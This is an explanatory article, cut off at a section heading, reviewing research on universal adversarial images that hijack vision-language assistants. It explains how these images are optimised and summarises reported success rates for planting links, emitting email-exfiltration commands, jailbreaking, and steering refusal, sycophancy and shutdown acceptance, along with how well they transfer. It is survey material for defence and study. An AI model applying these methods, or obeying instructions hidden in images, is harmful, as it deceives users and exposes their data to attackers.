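# Universal Adversarial Images Against Multimodal Assistants: How They Could Be Misused and Who Should Have Access to Them

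## What is a universal adversarial image?

A universal adversarial image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has computed to make an AI model give an answer the attacker chose, whatever the user asks. The targets are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text or actions, and the assistants that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build on them. Suppose someone posts such an image, and it looks like an ordinary photograph of a little-known castle. One person uploads it to an assistant and asks where the castle is. The assistant names the place and recommends a website that the attacker runs. Another person asks how old the castle is and gets the same recommendation. Neither typed anything unusual, and the attacker never contacted either of them.

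Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, made images that come close to being universal. They added a faint computed pattern to each of 15 ordinary pictures, then asked three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, questions about the pictures that they had not used when computing the patterns. The attacker's link appeared in 22%, 25% and 31% of the answers respectively, and in none when the pictures were clean. The images therefore fell well short of working on every assistant and every question, and each pattern was made for only one picture.

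### How a model reads a picture

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a vector, so pictures must be turned into vectors too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical open design from Alibaba. A vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. A small network then compresses every two-by-two block of these vectors into one "visual token" of the length that the language model uses. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in Qwen3-VL's predecessor, the picture's vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token", where an embedding is the vector that represents a token.

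The model condenses a picture's patches into a smaller number of visual tokens. Qwen3-VL uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 896 by 896 pixels yields 3,136 patches and, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), 784 visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 cuts the same picture into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The newer Qwen3.5 still inserts visual tokens into the stream of text tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

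In symbols, if *p* is the user's question and *x* the picture, the answer is

*y* = *D*( *T*(*p*) ⊕ *V*(*x*) ),

where *T* turns text into vectors, *V* is the vision encoder with its connecting network, ⊕ means placing the two lists of vectors side by side, and *D* is the language model. *D* never handles a pixel. If an attacker can change *V*(*x*), the language model has no second view of the picture to check it against, and vectors from a stranger's photograph enter the same computation as vectors from the user's question.

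### Why changes that people overlook can matter

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. If every pixel value changes by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each change is too small to notice, but a colour image of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million values, and the effects add up. Random noise of equal strength has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers share this weakness, which others had attributed to deep networks in particular. A vision encoder is not linear, but an attacker who has its weights can do much the same thing by computing a gradient, which shows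 how much a slight increase in each pixel value would change the output.

An early experiment with handwritten digits shows that computed changes to an image can cause more errors than much stronger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise that the digits became hardly readable, and a neural network still labeled about half of them correctly. Changes computed to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero at about a sixteenth of the strength.

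Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two for MiniGPT-4, where an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, compared with 10^128 combinations of 32 words drawn from a dictionary of 10,000. Pixel values can also change in fine steps, so an attacker can follow a gradient to adjust them, whereas a word has to be replaced whole.

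The pattern of changes is the perturbation, written δ, and the ordinary picture underneath is the carrier image. Most studies set a budget, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16, usually written 16/255, lets a value of 120 become anything from 104 to 136. Budgets differ between studies, and results vary with the budget. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) allowed 8/255, while the link experiment in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* allowed 32/255. The budget is a convenient but imperfect proxy for visibility, since two perturbations with the same budget can differ in how easily people spot them.

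### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients on it. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs, which is the position of any outsider attacking a commercial assistant. Partial, or grey-box, access falls between the two. For example, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the vision encoder, because many competitive models are publicly available. Of the 65 works tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that combine text with other media, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest assumed partial or mixed access.

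To attack a closed model, an attacker usually computes the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and then tries it on the closed one. If the image also works there, it has transferred. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as surrogates. The resulting images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

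"Misled" can mean several things. An untargeted attack only makes the answer wrong, while a targeted attack aims for a particular result, called the target output. This may be a general idea (the assistant describes a cat) or an exact string, such as a web address. The images that fooled the commercial assistants changed what the assistants perceived. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues stress that the model stays honest and within its rules, but answers about a different picture from the one on the user's screen. Success at changing what a model perceives is weak evidence that an attack can also make it output an attacker's link.

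### From classifiers to chat models

Research on adversarial images began with programs that put a single label on a picture. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 for pictures with imperceptible changes that flip the label. They found that many of these pictures also fooled networks other than the one they were computed on. For images of digits, 2% to 87% did so, depending on the pair of networks. Each picture needed its own perturbation until Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that worked on most pictures. These patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10, yet altered the label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked. The researchers did not choose the new labels, which tended to be a few dominant ones. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017),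 in *Adversarial Patch*, used a conspicuous printed sticker to produce a label they had chosen. When they laid it beside a banana, a classifier that had been 97% confident of "banana" reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker worked in scenes they had never seen, and they noted that anyone could download and print it.

Attacks on chat models that accept pictures followed in 2023. In June, Qi and colleagues published an image that made such models comply with requests they would normally refuse. In July, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) made two open chatbots output text chosen by an attacker in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, but they set no limit on how visible the changes could be. Later that year, Luke Bailey and colleagues forced outputs with small perturbations in *Image Hijacks*.

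### Universal across what?

"Universal" means that an attacker can reuse something without computing it again, and papers differ on what that something is.

The castle photograph is universal across questions, meaning the same image works whatever the user types. The link experiment tested this kind of universality with 60 unseen questions for each picture. An attacker needs it whenever a stranger will be asking the questions.

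A perturbation can instead be universal across carrier images, so that the same pattern works on a castle, a receipt or a selfie. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, define this formally. Given a target picture *x*ₜ, they look for the one δ within the budget that minimises

E*ₓ* E*f* [ *L*( *f*(*x* + δ), *f*(*x*ₜ) ) ].

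Here *x* is any ordinary picture, *f* is any of a family of models the attacker has no access to, and *L* measures how far the model's response to the altered picture is from its response to the target. E is the average over pictures and models. In their illustration, an older method's perturbation produces "cat" on the photograph it was made for but fails on another, while theirs produces "cat" on both. Once such a pattern exists, an attacker only has to add it to a new photograph.

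The average over *f* adds a third kind of reuse, across models. *VisInject* (2026) computes one image against several open models at once, and separately tests whether it also works on a deployed model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because a pattern computed for one network also fooled others. The pattern that transferred best changed the label on at least 53% of pictures for each of the five networks it was not made for.

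An attack can have one of these properties and lack the others. The pictures in the link experiment were reusable across questions, but the pattern on one picture was not designed to work on another. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats universality as one added constraint, that a single pattern must work for all inputs, and notes that there is no natural cut-off in success rate above which a perturbation counts as universal. A claim of universality therefore means little without details of what varied in the test and how often the attack worked.

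A flexible method differs from a universal image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' technique can put any prompt into any image, but each pairing of prompt and image took a new computation, and they left perturbations that work on every image to future work. Lu and colleagues need a new perturbation for each new target. The difference affects who can mount an attack, since anyone can copy a finished image but not everyone can run the method.

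### Who is attacking whom

In the case that matters most here, a third party plants the image and an innocent user's assistant processes it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues list a marketing email, a web page and the photograph on a job applicant's CV as possible routes. Even an assistant with no internet connection is exposed, because the user can supply the image. The attacker in *VisInject* controls only the pixels, not the question, the developer's standing instructions or the model's weights. Schlarmann and Hein's altered photographs leave the conversation normal until the user asks, for example, which stock to buy. On open models, the planted recommendation could still appear after more than 25 unrelated turns.

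In the other situation, the user is the attacker and wants a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues computed one image from 66 derogatory sentences and found that it also made MiniGPT-4 give instructions for violent crimes, a topic those sentences did not cover. *Align is not Enough* (2025) combines a universal image with a universal string of text for the same purpose.

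A high jailbreak rate is weak evidence of danger to an innocent user, because jailbreaking an assistant and deceiving its user are different problems. A jailbreaker writes the question, can try again as often as the service allows, and does not care if the picture looks odd. Someone who plants an image cannot see the question and gets one chance with each user, who will grow suspicious if the answer makes no sense. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* found that answers were relevant to the user's question 0% of the time with a jailbreak image made by the method of Qi and colleagues, and about 96% of the time with images designed to deceive a user.

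### Hidden patterns and readable text

A much cruder way to plant an instruction in a picture is to write it there as text. In this attack, called visual prompt injection, the model recognises the words and follows them instead of its user. The attacker needs no gradients, no surrogate model and hardly any skill. The text may be in plain view or in a shade so close to the background that people miss it. Even hidden text differs from an adversarial perturbation, because it works through the model's ability to read.

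In 2023, models often lacked that ability. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried written prompts on their two chatbots without success, and the models in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* could not reliably make out black letters on white. Developers have since worked hard to improve how well models read text in images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training data that include tens of millions of images of text, in dozens of languages. Better reading makes an assistant more useful with receipts and screenshots, but it also exposes the assistant to written instructions that older models could not have followed.

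Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, compared computed patches with plain text labels on CLIP. An attack succeeded if CLIP's top choice was the attacker's target. When the target was "cake", a computed patch 64 pixels wide succeeded on 81% of pictures. A plain text label succeeded on 19% when it covered a tenth of the picture and 83% when it covered six tenths. The computed patches also contained shapes resembling the target's written name, though nobody had put them there.

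## How can one image steer a model's answers?

A few numbers show how far small changes can move the score of a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum of pixel values. A colour picture of 384 by 384 pixels has 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 values. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that a budget of 16/255 is about 0.063. If an attacker moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its weight, the score rises by

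442,368 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 27.8.

If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, the typical shift, up or down, is

√442,368 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 0.04.

The computed pattern has 665 times the effect of the random one, even though both change every pixel value by the same amount. The gap widens with resolution because the effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of values, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. At twice the width and height, the shift would be about 111 for the computed pattern and 0.08 for the random one.

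*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares the effect to "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger. In one test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after a change aligned with its weights. The change could shift each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. This is a large shift, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them. The added pattern looked like neither digit.

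### What carries over to deep networks

On a deep network, the attacker uses the signs of the gradient instead of those of the weights. One such step, with the same budget, made a deeper digit classifier wrong 89.4% of the time. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time.

Later evidence contradicts the assumption that image classifiers are close to linear where the attack happens. Many classifiers are built from units that pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Along a straight line from one picture to another, such a network is a chain of linear pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to locate every bend exactly. The networks they examined bent more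 along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The gradient is therefore reliable only for a short distance, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute it after each. Vision-language models are even less linear, because their attention layers multiply vectors computed from the input by one another.

So the principle still holds for real models, but nobody can calculate from the number of pixels how far an answer will move, or prove that a search has found the best perturbation. Vulnerability isn't inevitable, because deep networks can in principle represent functions that resist small changes, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out. Ordinary training, however, does not encourage them to learn such functions.

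*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several rival explanations for why adversarial examples exist. Researchers found that these examples fill dense regions among possible pictures, so an early idea that they are rare, isolated pockets lost support. Another explanation is that networks learn features that help predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. If so, an adversarial pattern is partly made of real signal that people don't use, and two networks trained on similar data could share the weakness.

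### What the attacker optimises

A chat model produces sentences, so the attacker needs a score that measures how close the model is to the behaviour the attacker wants. Researchers have used three main kinds of score.

The most direct one measures how likely the model is to write particular words. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the target text consists of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

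−Σ*ᵢ* log *P*( *tᵢ* | *p*, *x* + δ, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁ ),

where *p* is the question and *x* the carrier image. Each term is small when the model gives the right token a high probability after the question, the altered picture and the part of the target that comes before it. The attacker follows the gradient from the words back through the language model and the vision encoder to the pixels, and so needs white-box access to all of them. Zhang and colleagues describe their images as "soft prompts", meaning that the visual tokens do the work of an instruction without corresponding to any words.

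Long exact texts are hard to force because the chance of an error grows with each token. If a model samples its words and gives each of 20 target tokens a probability of 95%, it produces the whole text only 36% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, found that a standard attack on image classifiers could not force exact text out of the open model LLaVA. With a better search method, they got the exact target in about 90% of trials on four open models. The trials combined five prompts, ten pictures and ten target texts, and each combination had its own perturbation, so none of the perturbations was universal.

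A second kind of objective ignores words and works on what the model sees. The attacker picks a target picture *x*ₜ and minimises the distance between its features and those of the altered carrier image:

‖ *V*(*x* + δ) − *V*(*x*ₜ) ‖².

*V* is the vision encoder, and the attacker doesn't need the language model. The question does not appear in the formula, so the model answers as if it saw something like the target picture, whatever the user asks. However, the attacker can change only what the picture appears to show. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) distinguish between altering the data in an image and hiding instructions in it. They tried informally to give a picture the same features as a written instruction, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier, but neither group could get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. A model's vectors for pictures and for text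 lie in somewhat separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap.

The third kind targets the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. People who run a model can change its behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to these numbers. They can find one by comparing the activations that go with opposite answers, such as refusing a request and complying with it. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, looked for an image that would have the same effect without anyone touching the model's internals while it runs. In simplified form, they minimised

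Σ*ₗ* ‖ *hₗ*(*p*, *x* + δ) − ( *hₗ*(*p*, *x*) + *sₗ* ) ‖²,

where *hₗ* stands for the activations at layer *l* and *sₗ* for the steering vector there. No target text appears in the formula. This suits an attacker who wants a general disposition, such as agreeing to everything, and is little use to one who needs a particular web address in the answer.

### From one case to many

All three objectives, as written, concern one picture and one model, and two of them also concern one question. To make a perturbation reusable, the attacker averages over whatever is going to vary, as Lu and colleagues did with pictures and models:

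minimise E*ₚ* E*ₓ* E*f* [ *L*(*f*, *p*, *x* + δ) ], with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

*L* is any of the three objectives, and questions *p* now vary along with carrier images *x* and models *f*. An attacker who needs only one kind of reuse drops the other averages. The attacker can't average over every possible question, so they use a sample and hope that the result also works on other questions.

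Each average makes the minimisation harder, because a single perturbation must work for every case, and one made for a particular case would work at least as well on it. In the linear example, suppose the attacker must raise two scores at once and their weights are unrelated. For half of the pixel values, the two weights have the same sign, so the same change raises both scores. For the other half, any change that raises one score lowers the other equally. Each score then rises by about 13.9 instead of 27.8. With 100 unrelated scores, each rises by about 2.2, which is still some fifty times what random changes achieve. This suggests why universal patterns can exist at all. The rise shrinks less when the scores are related, but if two scores have exactly opposite weights, no change can raise both.

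On this reasoning, universality across questions should be the easiest kind to achieve. The vision encoder in a typical model produces the same visual tokens from an image whatever the user types, so only the language model's part of the computation changes. A new carrier image changes the encoder's input as well. A new model may change everything, including the encoder, the language model and the input resolution. An attacker can also collect thousands of questions and photographs for free, but may have only three or four suitable open models to compute on, and success on three models is weak evidence that an image will work on a fourth.

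Bailey and colleagues confined their changes to a square patch and tested how its position affected the size it needed. When the patch was always in the same place, covering 7% of the picture was enough to force an exact sentence in 95% of trials. When it could land anywhere, the same pattern had to work in every position. A patch covering 29% of the picture then failed every time, and they needed one covering 51% to reach a success rate of 98%.

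### Four kinds of control from one image

*Image Hijacks* also reports the widest range of ways a single image can control a model. The researchers attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, to which they had full access, and tried four kinds of control. Some images made the model answer every question with the same sentence, which directed the user to a malicious website. Others made it write a command that would email the user's text to the attacker. Others were jailbreaks, and the rest made the model behave as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

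For the first two, the researchers computed each image on a public collection of 52,000 instructions and tested it on 1,000 others. The sentence counted as a success only if the model reproduced it exactly, and the email command only if it was valid and contained the user's text. The researchers judged by hand whether the model had made a reasonable effort to comply in 100 jailbreak answers, and did the same for answers to 20 questions about the Eiffel Tower. The table gives success rates by budget, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

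| Budget | Exact sentence | Email command | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | – | – | – | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

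The exact sentence never appeared at 2/255 and appeared 94% of the time at 4/255. Part of this jump probably comes from the scoring, which counts a sentence with one wrong character as a complete failure. The zeros also come from a single search method, and another method might find an image that works within those budgets. Still, 4/255 is a quarter of the budget most studies allow, so a white-box attacker has more than enough.

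The columns differ in how much the answer has to depend on the question, and a faint perturbation gave the least control when the answer had to fit the question. A fixed sentence doesn't depend on the question at all. The email command has to copy the user's text into a template, and its success rates are lower at most budgets. The false fact has to change some answers and leave others alone, and at 16/255 it worked on only two of the 20 questions. It had no obvious list of target sentences, so the researchers had the image reproduce the probabilities LLaVA would give every next token if someone had typed the false claim as an instruction. Where this worked, the model did more than repeat the claim. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber.

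The jailbreak success rate fell to 64% without a limit. The researchers had trained the images to make the model open by agreeing to the request, hoping it would then fulfil it. They suspect that the strongest images were trained to produce this opening so well that the model never went on to answer.

They also compared the images with strings of computed text added to the user's question. Text did nearly as well at jailbreaking, with an 82% success rate, but it produced the exact sentence in only 13.5% of trials and the email command in none. Most of the answers that failed the sentence test did contain the sentence, followed by a few stray tokens, so that gap is smaller than it looks. On this evidence, images outperform text more at controlling the exact output than at breaking safety training.

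The images worked poorly on models other than the ones they were computed on. Images computed on LLaVA never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, another open model, and images computed on BLIP-2 never produced it on LLaVA. An image computed on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP. It still scored 0% on BLIP-2, though it made the sentence somewhat more likely there. The loss fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is an average per token, the typical probability of the next correct token rose from under 1% to somewhere between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce a whole sentence.

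### One image against safety training

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, focused on jailbreaks and tested four open models. They computed each image on 100 harmless and 50 harmful questions, aiming for the same short phrase of agreement each time. In a variant, they picked the phrase at random from a set. They then tested the images on SafeBench, a collection of harmful requests covering 23 kinds of risk, and measured the share of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic judge, classed as unsafe.

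| What the model received | Phi-3.5 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.9% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| An agreeing phrase placed at the start of its answer | 40.1% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 45.3% |
| An image with one target phrase | 20.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| An image with several target phrases | 93.4% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 87.3% |
| An image with one target phrase, computed on the other three models | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 31.4% |

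The variant with several phrases achieved the highest rate, on Phi-3.5. This is the "up to 93%" in the abstract of *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, as revised on 13 February 2025. The image with one phrase did worse on Phi-3.5 and LLaVA than the text-only trick in the second row, despite the paper's claim that the images consistently beat the alternatives.

Varying the target phrase adds another average, which makes the attacker's search harder, yet it more than quadrupled success on Phi-3.5. An image computed for one phrase can become so specialised in that phrase that it achieves little else, as happened with the strongest jailbreaks in *Image Hijacks*. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports that patterns also overfit to the one model they come from, and its proposed remedy includes aiming for a meaning rather than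 exact words. Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that saving an image, which rounds its pixel values, was sometimes enough to break the attack, so they had the search allow for small random changes.

Making one image work on several models raised success in some cases and lowered it in others. With a single target phrase, success on LLaVA rose from 43.2% for an image made for LLaVA alone to between 71% and 96% for images made to work on two other models as well. With several phrases, there was less overfitting to reduce, and sharing an image mostly lowered success. On Qwen2-VL, success fell from 72.9% to between 24% and 42%.

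The last row of the table applies to a model whose internals the attacker can't access. On three of the four models, an image computed on the others produced rates of unsafe answers within about two percentage points of those for the question alone. LLaVA was the exception, at 31.4%, but it gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of the questions even without an attack. The figures support transfer to only this one weakly protected model, though Rahmatullaev and colleagues present the result as a sign that the images generalise to new architectures. *VisInject* later reused their method for a different purpose.

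The judge's ratings also call for some caution, partly because Llama Guard saw each answer without the question. When the researchers compared it with SafeBench's own panel of judges on an existing attack, Llama Guard classed 16% of Phi-3.5's answers as unsafe, while the panel classed only 4% that way. For LLaVA, Llama Guard's figure was lower than the panel's, at 29% against 38%. An answer can also agree to a harmful request without being much use. In one of the printed examples, LLaVA agrees to list popular pornographic parodies but names *Austin Powers* and *Scary Movie*, which aren't pornographic.

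### Turning a behaviour up or down

Phute and Balakrishnan's steering images have a subtler effect, making a behaviour either more or less likely. They tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, on refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and willingness to accept being shut down. Each test question came with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. The score is the probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour, as a percentage of the combined probability it gives to both answers, averaged over the questions. So a refusal score of 64.3 doesn't mean that the model refuses 64.3% of requests.

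That was LLaVA's refusal score with a plain grey picture. One steering image raised it to 83.1, and another lowered it to 41.7. Adding the steering vector directly to the activations gave a wider range, from 33.4 to 93.4, as one might expect, since the image imitates the vector. On Idefics2, however, the images had a larger effect than the vector. They moved the score from 52.0 to 94.0 or 23.1, while the vector moved it to 81.7 or 30.0. Written instructions were less dependable. Telling LLaVA to give users the benefit of the doubt slightly raised its refusal score, to 69.8.

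Images could shift some behaviours only slightly in one direction. LLaVA's sycophancy score started at 69.1. The image meant to raise it brought it only to 69.8, while the image meant to lower it brought it down to 39.3. The sycophancy test had just 50 questions, compared with 128 for refusal and 300 for shutdown.

The steering images barely affected LLaVA's unrelated abilities. On about 14,000 exam questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, LLaVA got 49.1% right with the grey picture and between 49.0% and 49.4% with the steering images. An operator who checked only general performance would not notice the steering.

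These scores show that an image can steer a model's answers, but not that a holiday photograph could have the same effect. The method treats a limit on pixel changes as optional, and the starting image was a grey square with some noise. A model's choice between two prepared answers is also easier to influence than what it writes freely in a conversation. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the image, but not to use it afterwards. VISOR++, a follow-up, addresses models whose weights the attacker has never had.

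## Does an image built on open models work on commercial assistants?

Whether such an image works depends on what the attacker wants it to do. Using only open models, researchers have made patterns that, in more than half of trials, change what GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 appear to see. They have had much less success with images meant to change how a model behaves, for example by making it comply with harmful requests. The two sets of results can seem contradictory, partly because both groups of researchers call their images "universal".

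### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

The largest study of jailbreak images found almost no transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a family of models that combine various vision encoders and language models. The researchers built 18 more by pairing six newer language models with three vision set-ups. Because many of these models share parts, the researchers could check whether an image transfers more easily to a model with the same vision encoder or language model.

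The researchers wanted each image to work with any harmful request. They computed it using requests paired with answers that a malicious user would find helpful, then tested it on requests they had held back. The largest of their three collections covered 51 harmful topics, with 48,000 pairs for computing the image and 12,000 for testing it. Each pixel could take any value, so the image did not have to look innocent. Claude 3 Opus judged whether each answer was both harmful and useful, so a model that produced nonsense did not count as jailbroken.

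Every image worked on the model the researchers used to compute it, whether or not that model's language component had gone through safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

Computing an image on several models at once did not make it work on other models. The researchers tried this with three groups of eight models, and each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Finding an image for eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model. This suggests that the search had enough freedom to exploit each model's own weaknesses without having to find one they all shared.

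*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported jailbreak images that transferred between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer did not open with a stock refusal, and they did not report how often the models complied without an attack. In one of their printed examples, LLaVA writes a fake news article about a politician. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the same request without an image, it wrote a nearly identical article.

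Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find transferable jailbreak images despite serious efforts, but they do not claim that such images are impossible. They tested no commercial assistants.

### Transfer between near-copies

The exceptions were models that were almost copies of one another. In one experiment, four models started from the same vision encoder, language model and random values in the network connecting the two. Three then received extra training data. An image computed on the first model raised the judge's score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

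Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers computed an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that model. After three passes, the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

One difference in training stopped an image from transferring between models. Some developers train the connecting network alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image computed on a model trained jointly from the start had no effect on one whose connecting network was first trained alone, although both started from identical parts. The researchers took this as a strong sign that transfer depends on how the connecting network passes visual information to the language model.

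Images computed on eight near-copies of a model transferred almost completely to a ninth, except when the ninth was the model whose connecting network had been trained alone first. Outsiders rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial assistant. They may have a better chance if a company built its product by lightly retraining an open model, because they can download the original and make near-copies by retraining it in various ways.

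### Why jailbreak images rarely transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this is because the search has too many possible images to choose from. A great many images will jailbreak any given model, and most of them may depend on something peculiar to that model. If so, adding a few more models to the search does little to narrow the choice, and restricting the image itself might help more.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* provides some support for this idea. It found that aiming for exact words leads to "spiky" solutions, which small differences between models can spoil. Its method aims for a meaning instead and also restricts the image, and the paper reports that the resulting images transfer much better. So the earlier failures were at least partly due to researchers' methods, and a better method may yet produce jailbreak images that work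 on many models.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, look instead at how models represent information internally. Two models can give the same answers while storing information differently. A deceptive input would then affect both models in the same way, but making the same change to their internal representations may affect each model differently.

The researchers prove this for a simple case. Let a model's output be

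*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where φ turns the input *x* into *H* internal numbers and *w* holds their weights. A second model stores *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) instead and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to *x* affects them equally. If the attacker adds δ directly to the internal numbers, however, the output shifts by *w* · δ in the first model and by *w* · *Q*δ in the second.

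Suppose the attacker picks the best δ for the first model and *Q* is random. The shift in the second model is then as likely to go the wrong way as the right way, and its average size, relative to the shift in the first, is about

√( 2 / π*H* ).

For *H* = 4,096, a common size in language models with about seven billion parameters, this comes to 1.2%. The chance that the second shift is at least a tenth as large as the first is below three in a billion.

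Experiments on real models mostly fit this pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the researchers had not used to compute them. Changes to the internal numbers seldom transferred. The researchers also tried text jailbreaks on 16 Prismatic models, the family that had resisted image jailbreaks. They computed each string on two of the models and tested it on the other 14, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

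Internal changes did transfer between language models that store information in similar ways. The researchers retrained a small Llama 3 model on three different collections of text and saved 13 versions along the way. Jailbreaks added as vectors at the start of the input often worked as well on other versions as on the one the researchers attacked. These versions' internal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Between models that different developers built independently, the similarity was below 0.05.

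Gupta and colleagues argue that, although pixels are part of the input, an image affects the language model more like a change to the columns than like the forged receipt. The language model receives only the vectors from the connecting network, which developers train separately for each model. Among the models the researchers could compare, no two had similar vectors at this point for the same 100 pictures. The jailbreaks did transfer when the researchers bypassed the pixels and computed changes directly to these vectors, but an outsider can't do this to an assistant that accepts only pictures and text.

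The proof does not fully explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. It implies that a pixel change would work equally well on two models that compute the same function. Since jailbreak images rarely transfer, real models must respond differently to them, even if they agree about ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. They tested only models with a separate vision encoder, not designs that process pictures and text together from the start.

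### One pattern that makes any picture look like the target

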